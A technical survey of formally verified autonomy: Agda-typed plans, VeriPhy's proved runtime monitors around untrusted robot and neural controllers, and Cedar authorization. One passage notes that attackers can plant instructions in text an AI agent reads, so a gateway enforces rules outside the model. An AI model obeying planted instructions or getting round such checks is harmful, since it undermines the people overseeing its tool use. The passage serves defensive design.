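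One requirement is that a taxi never starts a trip without fuel. A planner can estimate fuel use, but a diversion may increase it. They give the handler a type that mentions the amount of fuel:

```
Action → World × Fuel (suc n) → World × Fuel n
```

Here `suc n` means n + 1, so the handler needs at least one unit of fuel and returns with one unit less. A programmer who forgets to check the tank gets a type error, because `Fuel 0` does not fit the type. The taxi plan finishes with three units of fuel, but with two, execution stops before the last trip and returns an error containing the action and the current world. Type checking proves that the program never starts a trip on an empty tank, but not that the plan will finish.

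The other requirement is that the company doesn't favour drivers of one gender. PDDL has no convenient way to count the drivers of each gender and compare percentages, whereas in Agda this takes a few short functions. For each gender, the share of trips must not fall below the share of drivers by more than a limit, which depends on a number called the margin. Journeys without a passenger don't count, and the rule applies only once the company has assigned ten trips per driver.

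Suppose the company has five women and five men, and the margin is 5. Each gender makes up 50% of the drivers, so its share of trips must be at least 50 − 50/5 = 40%. The rule takes effect at the hundredth trip. If women have driven 38 of the first 99 trips and the plan gives the next one to a woman, their share becomes 39%. This is below 40%, so the program refuses the trip, even though the trip would have made the distribution more equal. The type checker ensures that the program follows the definition of fairness, but the definition can have unwanted results.

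For this work, the group went back to two typing rules like those of 2019 and dropped the frame rule. As printed, the new rules don't check that an action's effects are consistent. If a taxi drives from a location to the same location, the update function adds the taxi there and then removes it. If removal deletes every copy of an atom, the resulting state has no location for the taxi. The automatic translation from 2020 no longer fitted the new definitions, so the group translated the taxi example by hand. *Planning problems as types, plans as programs* (Hill, 2023) later presented several systems of rules for checking plans in Agda, with automation.

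### Verification inside the program

Schwaab and colleagues call their approach intrinsic verification because the proof is part of the code that implements the plan. Other approaches check the plan with an external tool, such as VAL or a model checker. The domain and the program are also written in the same language, so no interpreter has to translate one into the other after the check.

The difference is smaller than this suggests. In the Agda code, `plan1` has the type `Plan`, which is the type of all sequences of actions. The statement that it leads from the initial state to the goal is a separate formula, and the proof of that statement is a separate term called `Derivation`. The evaluator accepts any value of type `Plan` without requiring this proof, so a programmer can run an unchecked plan. A stricter evaluator could also require the proof as an input, much as the fairness handler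 requires a proof that each trip is fair.

Agda lets the plan, the handler and the proofs refer to each other. The soundness theorem is about the same evaluator that the programmer runs, and the handler's type includes the fuel requirement. With a separate validator, someone would have to connect its result to the executing program in some other way.

Hill and colleagues acknowledge that much of their work could be repeated in another proof assistant. They say Isabelle/HOL has more extensive mathematical libraries, but they prefer Agda because programmers can add a requirement to a type as they write the code.

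### A block on top of itself

Neither approach protects against a mistake in the domain. Suppose the author of the 2020 version of Blocksworld had forgotten the constraint x ≠ y, and the user wants b off the table and the hand free:

¬onTable b ∧ handEmpty

Picking up b and putting it on a or c achieves this. So does putting b on itself, which the model allows because a held block still counts as clear. All three plans have two actions, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan may return the physically impossible one.

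After the second action of that plan, the state contains `on b b`⁺, `handEmpty`⁺, `holding b`⁻, `clear b`⁻ and `onTable b`⁻. This state includes the goal, so the type checker accepts the plan. The 2020 consistency rule doesn't reject it, because no atom has both polarities. VAL and the validator in Isabelle/HOL would accept the plan too.

The 2019 version could not contain this error because it listed actions for particular blocks, and the only two that put one block on another were b on c and a on b. The error became possible in the more convenient version, in which x and y can stand for any blocks.

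An author who thinks of the problem can easily fix it by restoring the constraint or by making a held block no longer clear. The author could also prove in Agda that no action ever puts a block on itself. Schwaab and colleagues hoped that dependent types would help with general rules of this kind, such as that the hand is never both empty and holding something, but someone still has to think of each rule.

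*Increasing confidence in dependently typed programs*, a thesis from St Andrews, deals with this problem more generally. Complex types are themselves programs and can contain errors, so a program may match its type even though the type doesn't express what people wanted. The thesis offers a tool that generates types and code from diagrams, which may be easier to check by eye, and a way to test types against stated properties. A test for blocks that rest on themselves would probably reveal the missing constraint in the Blocksworld domain quickly, but again someone would have to choose to run it.

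### From a list of facts to a robot

Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick write that their compiled plans "can be deployed directly on robots", and that the programs carry their correctness proofs. Both claims need qualification.

The phrase "proof-carrying" comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In his method, the recipient of a program also receives a proof about its machine code and checks the proof before running the program. The proofs about plans instead apply to Agda definitions. Agda's tools then translate these definitions into Haskell or an executable file, and the 2020 paper proves nothing about that translation, so a robot that receives the executable has no proof about it to check.

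Deployment is the larger problem. The compiled Blocksworld program finishes in 0.02 seconds because its handler only updates a list of atoms. The handler sends no commands to motors and reads no sensors, so on a robot the list would show a finished tower before the arm had moved.

An engineer could write a new handler that sends commands to the arm. The soundness theorem would apply only if that handler were well-formed, which would mean that whenever b is clear and on the table and the hand is empty, the arm lifts b and changes nothing else. Nobody can prove that in Agda. The theorem therefore shows only that if every action does what the domain describes, the plan reaches its goal. This is useful to know, but a separate validator establishes the same thing.

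If the gripper slips while picking up b, the program still adds `holding b` to its list and continues. The arm moves over c and opens its empty gripper, then picks up a and releases it where the top of b should be. Block a drops onto c or falls off, but the program returns a list that contains `on a b` and `on b c`. The plan is a fixed sequence with no branches or loops, so it has no step for detecting the slip and trying again.

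In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that combine learned skills with planning, Quartey (2026) argues that a plan can be correct by construction only relative to its specification, its action model, and the way its symbols refer to real objects. A valid transition in the action model may not match what happened. For instance, commanding a gripper to close isn't enough evidence that the robot is holding the object. A skill may also stop because it timed out or failed, so its ending doesn't show that it had its intended effects.

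Even when every action works as described, a symbolic plan leaves many decisions open. Quartey mentions the choice of grasp, the robot's position and direction of approach, and whether there is enough room to move the object. If no suitable movement exists, the robot may need a different plan. The Agda program contains no planner; other software finds the plan beforehand. A robot that replans after a failure would also need a new proof, and in the 2020 tests type-checking took at least ten seconds per plan. Chandler and colleagues replaced their robot's model checker partly because a delay of about three seconds was too long.

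The group's position had changed by 2021, when Hill and colleagues wrote only that one can imagine putting such code on robots in future. They consider simulation the most promising use, partly because industries such as car manufacturing restrict which programming languages engineers may use. In their proposal, engineers first run the plan in a simulated environment to check requirements such as fuel and fairness. Separate, unverified software then carries out the plan while a monitor compares the real surroundings with the simulation. The simulation's results remain valid as long as the two agree.

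They also suggest replacing the fuel counter with a real measurement, which would give the program at least one fact from outside. They leave open what the robot should do when a check fails. One idea for future work is to turn the situation at the point of failure into a new planning problem, but the program would first need information about that situation.

Quartey instead trains robot skills that produce movements together with estimates of which atoms are true. A planner can compare these estimates with the expected effects and choose another skill if they differ. The robot updates the estimates from its cameras as it works, so a slipped block can in principle change the plan. However, the estimates are predictions by the same learned model that controls the arm, and Quartey does not treat them as independent measurements of whether an action succeeded.

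## VeriPhy: compiling a verified robot model to machine code

The compiled Agda plans never read a sensor, so they keep running even after a block has slipped. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolchain whose models include the robot's motion and whose proofs extend from the model down to the machine code. The finished program checks each new sensor reading against the model's assumptions. The main example is a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle and must not hit it.

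### The corridor robot

A robot's software picks a speed a few times per second, and between these decisions the robot moves continuously. Researchers call such a combination of discrete steps and continuous change a hybrid system. The Liverpool group left the continuous part to control engineers, but a hybrid program describes both parts in one notation:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
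| x := * | Set x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| x′ = e & Q | Let x change at the rate e for any length of time while Q stays true |

In the corridor model, d is the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, and t the time since its last decision. There are also two constants, the top speed V and the longest delay ε between decisions. The model has a controller and a plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical part:

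- drive: ?(d ≥ εV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)
- stop: v := 0
- controller: (drive ∪ stop); t := 0
- plant: d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε

After a decision, the robot may have to keep its speed for ε seconds, and it covers at most εV metres in that time. It is therefore allowed to drive only if it has at least that much room, but it is always allowed to stop. The model assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which is nearly true of a slow robot with good brakes.

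Differential dynamic logic (dL) adds two operators to ordinary logic. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of the hybrid program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. The safety theorem is

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(controller; plant)*] d ≥ 0

If the robot starts on the right side of the obstacle, it stays there no matter how many decisions it makes or which permitted speeds it picks. The theorem doesn't fix the top speed or the delay, so a single proof covers every value of both.

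Bohrer and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for dL. For models of this size, KeYmaera X usually finds the proof automatically once the user supplies the right invariants. The important one here is

d ≥ v(ε − t)

which means that the robot has room to keep its current speed until its next decision is due. Just after a decision, t is 0. If the robot chose to drive, then d ≥ εV ≥ εv, and if it chose to stop, the right-hand side is 0. As the robot moves, both sides shrink at the same rate v, so the inequality stays true. Because t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side never becomes negative, and so neither does d.

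Suppose ε is 0.2 s and V is 0.5 m/s, so εV is 0.1 m. At a distance of 0.08 m, the model allows the robot only to stop. This is a little stricter than necessary, because the test uses the top speed instead of the speed the robot chooses. At 0.3 m/s, the robot would cover only 0.06 m before its next decision.

### Two monitors and a fallback

The model cannot run directly because it allows any speed between 0 and V without specifying which one the motors should use. Bohrer and colleagues left the choice open on purpose, since matters such as saving battery power do not affect safety. An unverified controller picks the speed, and VeriPhy generates a program called a sandbox that surrounds the controller and checks each choice.

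The checks come from ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X that turns a verified model into runtime monitors. The first is the controller monitor, which tests whether the model allows a decision. Here a plus sign marks a value after the decision:

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ ε ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

The large bracket covers the model's two options, driving and stopping. The remaining conditions require sensible constants, a clock reset to zero and an unaltered distance measurement. ModelPlex also produces a dL proof that the model's controller could have made any decision that meets all the conditions.

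After the robot has moved and read its sensors again, the plant monitor tests whether the surroundings still fit the model:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The model predicts an exact distance, d − vt⁺, but real sensors would almost never report exactly that. ModelPlex therefore checks readings against the invariant from the safety proof, which is looser. If the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and reads its sensor 0.1 s after a decision, the invariant requires a distance of at least 0.05 m. A reading of 0.30 m passes even if the model predicted 0.35 m, because it is well above that minimum.

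The sandbox repeats these steps:

1. It asks the unverified controller for a speed.
2. If the controller monitor accepts the speed, the sandbox keeps it. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback, which is to stop.
3. It sends the result to the motors.
4. It reads the sensors.
5. If the plant monitor accepts the readings, the loop starts again. Otherwise the sandbox leaves the loop and reports a violation.

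KeYmaera X then proves the safety theorem again for this loop in place of the original model.

### Why the controller can be anything

In the version of the loop that KeYmaera X verifies, the controller's proposal is v⁺ := *, so the proof covers every speed a controller could propose. The speed may come from hand-written C, a neural network or a random number generator. Engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof, whereas an agent checked with AJPF must be checked again after every change. Rounding errors inside the network don't matter either, because the sandbox checks only the speed the network outputs.

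The controller must still run in separate memory. If it could overwrite the sandbox's variables, it could replace a distance of 0.08 m with 8 m, and the monitor would let the robot drive. The controller must also respond in time. If a cycle takes longer than ε, the plant monitor reports a violation, but the robot has already travelled further than the model allows for.

The sandbox doesn't make a bad controller useful. If a controller always proposes a negative speed, the robot will stay safe but won't move.

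A plant violation is more serious, because the fallback is provably safe only in surroundings that fit the model. Suppose the robot is 0.10 m from a trolley and driving towards it at 0.5 m/s when the trolley starts rolling towards the robot at the same speed. After 0.06 s the distance is 0.04 m, but the plant monitor requires 0.07 m. If the sandbox reads its sensor at that moment, it reports a violation, which means the safety guarantee no longer applies. The robot can brake, but the trolley may still roll into it. If the next reading comes after 0.1 s or more, they have already collided.

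### Intervals instead of real numbers

The monitors are formulas about real numbers, which a processor can't store exactly. VeriPhy represents each value as an interval whose lower and upper bounds are 32-bit integers. Each operation produces an interval that contains every possible result. If a bound no longer fits into 32 bits, VeriPhy replaces it with a special value for infinity.

A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown. In the slides for their talk, Bohrer and colleagues give the example of π between 3 and 4 and e between 2 and 3. Then π < e is false, π < e + 3 is true, and π < e + 1 is unknown, because both sides lie between 3 and 4. The sandbox treats an unknown result from either monitor as a failure.

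On their robot, they measured time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres. In these units, εV in the example above is 200 × 500 = 100,000. If the controller proposes 300 mm/s, the result depends on the distance:

| Distance in µm | Is d ≥ 100,000? | What the sandbox does |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80,000 | False | Stops the robot |
| Between 99,900 and 100,100 | Unknown | Stops the robot |
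| Exactly 150,000 | True | Accepts 300 mm/s |

If the controller itself proposes to stop, the monitor accepts in all three cases, because "unknown or true" is true.

An Isabelle/HOL proof shows that if the interval version of a formula is true or false, the formula has the same truth value for the real numbers inside the intervals. An unknown result implies nothing about the formula's truth. Limited precision can therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily, but it can't make the robot drive when driving would violate the model.

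The middle row of the table needs a sensor that reports its own uncertainty, but the program VeriPhy generates doesn't use one. It stores each reading as a zero-width interval, so the proof assumes exact sensors. Bohrer and colleagues say wider intervals could in principle represent sensor error.

### A compiler with a proof

In the last stage, VeriPhy generates the sandbox as a program in CakeML, a functional language whose compiler has been proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. Another HOL4 proof connects this program to the interval version of the loop, and the compiler translates the program into machine code for ARM or x64 processors. The compiler's correctness proof shows that the machine code does what the source program specifies, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. The verified plan validator lacked this guarantee because an unverified Standard ML compiler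 translated its extracted code.

The CakeML program interacts with the outside world through six external functions, which supply the constants, read the sensors, get the controller's decision, operate the motors, determine when the loop ends, and handle violations. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what these functions should do. An engineer writes the functions in C, and nobody proves that they meet the specification. If the distance driver returns the wrong number, the sandbox's decision will be provably correct for that number but possibly unsafe at the actual distance.

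Other projects now use the same compiler. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reuses its lower stages, which produce code for six processor architectures, to compile a language suited to device drivers. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) also uses the compiler, for a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code. *HELIX* (2026) instead compiles control software to LLVM IR, an intermediate language shared by many compilers. Its end-to-end proof for one control operator includes a numerical analysis, but connecting the generated code to the proof still took some manual work.

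### What remains trusted

VeriPhy uses three proof assistants because none could handle every step from model to machine code. KeYmaera X supports proofs about hybrid programs but not about machine words, and HOL4 has the CakeML compiler but no theory of hybrid systems. The group connected them through Isabelle/HOL because it already had libraries for machine words and a formalisation of dL, which Bohrer describes on the project page *KeYmaera X Verification*.

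The VeriPhy team made KeYmaera X export its proofs and wrote a separate proof checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The checker and its correctness proof added about 7,000 lines to an earlier development of 15,000. Checking a sandbox proof of around 200,000 steps inside Isabelle/HOL would have taken days, so they translated the checker into HOL4 by hand and compiled it with CakeML. The compiled checker checked the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. If a bug in the core of KeYmaera X produces a false theorem, it will now go unnoticed only if the checker fails too.

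Users still have to trust the following:

- the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines together
- the hand translation from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4
- the handwritten parser that reads the exported proofs
- the solvers that settle questions of real arithmetic, whose answers the proof checker assumes to be correct
- the memory isolation between the controller and the sandbox
- the external functions, the sensors, the motors and the processor

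The arithmetic solvers are probably the weakest of the purely mathematical items, because they are complicated programs and every proof about motion depends on them. Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist, but they were too slow for large problems, so Bohrer and colleagues did not use them.

### The physical robot

The corridor sandbox was tested on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. It has a top speed of 25 cm/s and a laser distance sensor with an error of up to 3 cm. One control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver was written in Python. With ε set to 220 milliseconds, the robot needs at least 5.5 cm of room to drive.

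In each run, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. They tried two controllers:

| Controller | Behaviour | Controller monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps a set speed and stops in time | No violations |
| B | Jumps to top speed near the obstacle | Violation, so the fallback stops the robot |

The fallback took control about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The takeover distance is below 5.5 cm because the robot can travel several centimetres between checks. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

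The remaining 2.6 cm come from a safety margin that the proof doesn't cover. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the robot needs about 2.5 cm to brake from top speed, so the group built this distance into the sensor readings. They give the total margin for sensor and motor errors as about 3 cm. Using intervals for the sensor's 3 cm error instead would have forced the robot to stop at any reading below 8.5 cm. The sensor also detects only about 94% of obstacles, and a monitor cannot react to the rest.

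The simulations included sensor disturbances and an obstacle that deliberately drove at the robot. Small disturbances caused no violations, while large ones and the hostile obstacle triggered the plant monitor. According to the paper's text, the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption of the corresponding graph mentions collisions caused by the environment. The theorem guarantees nothing in the runs that triggered the monitor.

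Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the monitors don't raise "excessive false alarms", but they don't report the number of false alarms or runs. The experiments therefore show that the approach can work on cheap hardware, but not how often the monitors would interrupt a robot in daily use.

### Following waypoints

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from a robot that drives straight at low speed, which is a very easy case, to vehicles that steer and accelerate. A planner supplies waypoints joined by lines and arcs, each with a range of permitted speeds, and the vehicle must stay within a set tolerance of the path.

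The model puts the vehicle at the origin, so the waypoint (x, y) moves towards it:

x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

The controller chooses the curvature k and the acceleration a. When the vehicle drives straight, k is 0 and the waypoint approaches at speed v.

The controller monitor must now check further ahead. Suppose a car drives straight at a constant 10 m/s, the limit at the next waypoint is 5 m/s, the car can brake at 5 m/s², and decisions are at most 0.1 s apart. The car travels up to 1 m before its next decision and then needs (10² − 5²)/(2 × 5) = 7.5 m to slow down. With a tolerance of 1 m, it must reach 5 m/s at least 1 m before the waypoint. The monitor therefore accepts the decision only if the waypoint is at least 9.5 m away.

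The group proved that the vehicle is within the speed range whenever it is within the tolerance of its waypoint (safety), and that it can always still reach the waypoint, provided it is moving forward and hasn't passed it (liveness). The safety proof relies on an invariant that keeps the vehicle close to the path. Without the liveness theorem, a model that forced every vehicle to park would count as a success. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and reruns in KeYmaera X in 23 seconds, while the liveness proof took 589 and reruns in 73 seconds. Neither theorem rules out collisions, so the planner has to choose a path that avoids obstacles.

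They tested the compiled monitors in the driving simulator AirSim with a tolerance of 1 m. The controllers included a crude one that switched between hard left and hard right, and a smoother one that steered in proportion to the error. Amateur human drivers served as a comparison:

| Course and driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller monitor failures | Plant monitor failures |
|---|---|---|---|
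| Medium turns, crude | 4.3 | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| Medium turns, smooth | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Medium turns, human | 9.92 | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, smooth | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Tight turns, human | 9.66 | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Fast curves, smooth | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Fast curves, human | 28.9 | 0.29% | 48% |

No run broke the safety property, and only the crude controller failed to finish a course, which was the one with fast curves. In this version, the car brakes after a plant violation and then returns to normal control. Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the smooth controller on the two slower courses. On the fast course, the car's simulated physics differed so much from the model that the guarantees applied only about a third of the time.

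### Learned controllers

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a neural network as the untrusted controller. The network drives a simulated car along a single lane by braking, accelerating or doing neither. They proved in KeYmaera X that a car can avoid the vehicle in front forever if it always keeps enough braking distance, and they used ModelPlex to derive the monitor.

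In a further test, the vehicle in front braked hard. The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, but it never crashed with the monitor, which was an ordinary Python program without VeriPhy's verified compilation. Few emergency stops had occurred in the network's training, and it had learned to rely on stronger brakes than the specification guarantees. A second method, called shielding, also prevented every crash. It selects the network's most probable action among those the monitor allows, instead of replacing an unsafe action with a fixed fallback.

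The monitor formula can also be used to check a network in advance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a specialised tool to try to prove that the network's output satisfies the monitor in every state that the invariant allows. If the proof succeeds, the network needs no monitor while driving. When Prebet and colleagues tried this, the tool returned 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. They trained a second network with more emergency braking, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Starting from inputs in these regions, they produced 4,852 crashes in the standard simulation.

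Much of their trouble came from the simulator. The networks supplied with it had a "brake" action that only lowered the target speed. If a car travelling at 10 had a target of 20, "braking" could lower the target to 15, and the car would still speed up. The proof applied to the written specification, in which braking always slows the car, so they had to train new networks with a different setting. Even then, the simulator produced some crashes in which the car had braked as hard as it could, contrary to the theorem. They traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps.

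A fixed model can also be too cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proves safety for a family of models with adjustable bounds, which the controller can tighten while it runs. For example, a robot could start with a pessimistic assumption about its brakes and revise it after observing them. In follow-up work described in *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer replaced the logical foundation with games between a controller and its surroundings, to make execution more robust and support more kinds of model.

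### Monitoring a full driving system

Autoware is an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) compared its steering and speed control with a slightly modified version of the 2019 waypoint model. Newer releases of KeYmaera X lacked some of the proof procedures that the old proofs used, so Ishii re-proved both theorems from scratch.

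Ishii modified Autoware to record its target waypoints, ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and checked the recordings afterwards with a handwritten Python script. Each recording contained many approaches to a waypoint. The results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed were:

| Approaches to a waypoint | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
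| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition on the way | 6.8% | 11.5% |

The zeros are encouraging, but the liveness theorem alone doesn't explain them. The theorem guarantees that some sequence of decisions leads to the target, but Autoware might not follow it. The analysis also left out approaches that the recordings didn't cover completely, and 19 tasks in the detailed simulator produced no recording.

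The script ran after each drive, so it could not have stopped the car when a condition failed. Ishii considers the script fast enough to run on board, but leaves onboard use and the fallback it would need to future work.

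## Cedar: a proved model tested against the production program

VeriPhy's sandbox checks an untrusted controller's proposed speed before it reaches the motors. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar arrangement for AI agents that run on language models. These agents act by calling tools, which are programs for tasks such as looking up a customer, sending money or issuing a refund. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against rules written in a declarative language called Cedar, and blocks any call the rules do not allow.

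Someone may attack one of these agents on purpose, whereas a robot mostly has to cope with accidents. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two AWS scientists explain that language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so an attacker can plant instructions in text that the agent reads. They therefore treat the model as untrusted and enforce the rules outside it. AWS introduced Policy at the end of 2025 and released it fully in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

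Amazon originally designed Cedar for ordinary applications, where it decides, for example, who may read a shared to-do list. Its developers proved theorems about a model of Cedar's engine. The production engine is a separate program, which they test on random inputs to check that it agrees with the model.

### A policy for refunds

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context. For AI agents, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the principal is the authenticated caller, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the tool's inputs.

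AWS gives two rules for an agent that issues refunds, slightly shortened here:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The first rule permits refunds below $500. The second forbids a refund once more than 90 days have passed since the order. Cedar allows a request only if it satisfies at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule:

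| Refund | Age of order | `permit` satisfied? | `forbid` satisfied? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 10 days | Yes | No | Allow |
| $120 | 120 days | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| $500 | 10 days | No | No | Deny |

The last row may surprise the person who asked for the rule. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement for a similar tool sets a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule below it, like the one here, uses `< 500`. An engine that follows the rule correctly will refuse a $500 refund, which the requirement allows.

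### The model and the proofs

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) call their method verification-guided development. They modeled three components in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, so the model can run. The evaluator checks whether a request satisfies a single rule. The authorizer combines the results into a decision. Before anyone uses the rules, the validator checks them against a schema that lists the possible actions and their input types. The production versions are in Rust, an ordinary language for fast programs.

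The central step of the Lean authorizer is only a few lines long, so a reader can check it by reading it. It gathers the `forbid` and `permit` rules that the request satisfies, and allows the request if they include at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rules.

An earlier model was written in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* uses it to show how a proof catches a mistake. The example is an authorizer that denies any request that satisfies a `forbid` rule and allows all others. This version lets `forbid` override `permit`, but it would allow the $500 refund in the table, which satisfies neither rule. When the developers try to prove in Dafny that every allowed request satisfies some `permit` rule, the proof fails.

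For the Lean model, Disselkoen and colleagues proved that:

- a request that satisfies any `forbid` rule is denied
- a request that satisfies no `permit` rule is denied (they also list this the other way round, as "every allowed request satisfies a `permit` rule")
- the order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference
- the engine can skip rules that its index marks as irrelevant without changing the decision
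- a rule that passes the validator never causes a type error
- every function finishes

The theorem about type errors matters for security because the engine ignores any rule whose evaluation fails. Suppose the 90-day rule contained the typo `orderDat`. The rule would fail on every request, and the engine would apply only the `permit` rule, so the agent could refund orders of any age. The validator rejects the misspelled rule in advance.

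That theorem also took most of the work, as the line counts show:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust program | Rust tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 | 7,061 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 | 9,798 |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 | 3,599 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | None | None |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 | 20,458 |

Disselkoen and colleagues describe the models as a tenth the size of the Rust code. Excluding the parser, which has no model, the Rust code is about seven times the size of the models. It is longer partly because it contains optimisations and detailed error messages.

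The proofs led Cedar's developers to four bugs, all in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs, and they found it because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function finishes. They found the other three while trying to prove the theorem about type errors.

### The same inputs for both programs

None of these theorems applies directly to the Rust program. The developers use differential testing to check that it agrees with the model. They generate random rules, data and requests, run both programs on them, and compare the answers. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day, and Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, puts the total at about 100 million tests a night.

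A purely random rule would usually mention an action or attribute that doesn't exist, so the test would reach only error-handling code. The main generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then rules and requests that refer to that data. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just `true` or `false`. The developers added another generator that reduced that share to 9.7%.

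They also test the Rust program alone against stated properties. For example, if it prints a rule as text and reads the text back in, it should get the same rule. Together with the proofs, these methods found 25 bugs:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing the two authorizers, including their evaluators | 6 |
| Comparing the two validators | 4 |
| Testing properties of the Rust program alone | 11 |

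When the two programs disagree, either can be at fault, including the Lean model. In one case, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another, neither program was clearly wrong. An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a text, but the two programs counted it differently. An "é" written as an "e" followed by a separate accent can be counted as three bytes, two character codes, or one visible letter. The developers decided that the feature would confuse users and removed it before release.

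Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. Three were in functions that no test called, and three involved malformed input, which the generators do not produce systematically. The other three were in code that the tests ran, but the generators never produced an input that triggered them. One of these was the validator's endless loop, which the proofs had revealed. Another was an error in how the Rust evaluator handled `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. This is the most worrying of the nine because many access rules depend on that operator.

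It is possible to estimate how much a clean night of testing establishes. If the programs disagreed on a share p of generated inputs, and the tests were independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 100 million tests would be

(1 − p)^100,000,000

This is below 5% if p is more than about 3 in 100 million. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the generators draw them, and an attacker can choose an input deliberately. If an error occurred for only one particular 64-bit number, uniformly random tests at this rate would take about 500 million years on average to hit it. The testing tool finds such a number faster when it has its own branch in the code, because the tool prioritises inputs that reach code it has not yet run.

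The nightly comparison keeps the model from going out of date, which is what happened to the Remote Agent's model. If Cedar's developers change the Rust program's behaviour and forget to update the model, the tests are likely to fail. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) write in *Cedar* that this forces them to keep the model and its proofs up to date.

### Why the developers did not prove the production program correct

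The developers could have written all of Cedar in Lean and compiled it, much as Abdulaziz and Lammich extracted their plan validator from Isabelle/HOL. Disselkoen and colleagues objected that few programmers know Lean and that it lacks many useful libraries. Lean also compiles to C, so an engineer tracing a failure might have to step through generated C code and work out which Lean code it came from. And because C is not memory-safe, a bug in Lean's compiler could open a security hole. Speed was not an obvious obstacle, since the Lean authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds per input in the tests and the Rust one took 10.

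Another Amazon team did take this route. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how it wrote a different authorization engine in Dafny, proved it correct and compiled it to Java. The paper reports that the generated Java had to be readable, partly so that engineers could debug and trust it. The team also compared the engine's behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from production, which reflect real use better than generated inputs do. According to AWS, this engine handles a billion calls per second, so a company that can build its own compiler can overcome the difficulties with extraction.

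The remaining option was to verify the Rust code itself. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools of 2024 covered too little of Rust and its standard library, and that programmers would have to rewrite natural code in awkward ways for every release. This objection is weaker now. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs, some written by AI agents, about production Rust code. *Kani*, a paper on a model checker for Rust, reports that a project to verify Rust's standard library runs more than 16,000 checks on each code change. However, cryptographic functions have unusually precise specifications, and Cedar's developers still relied on differential testing in 2026.

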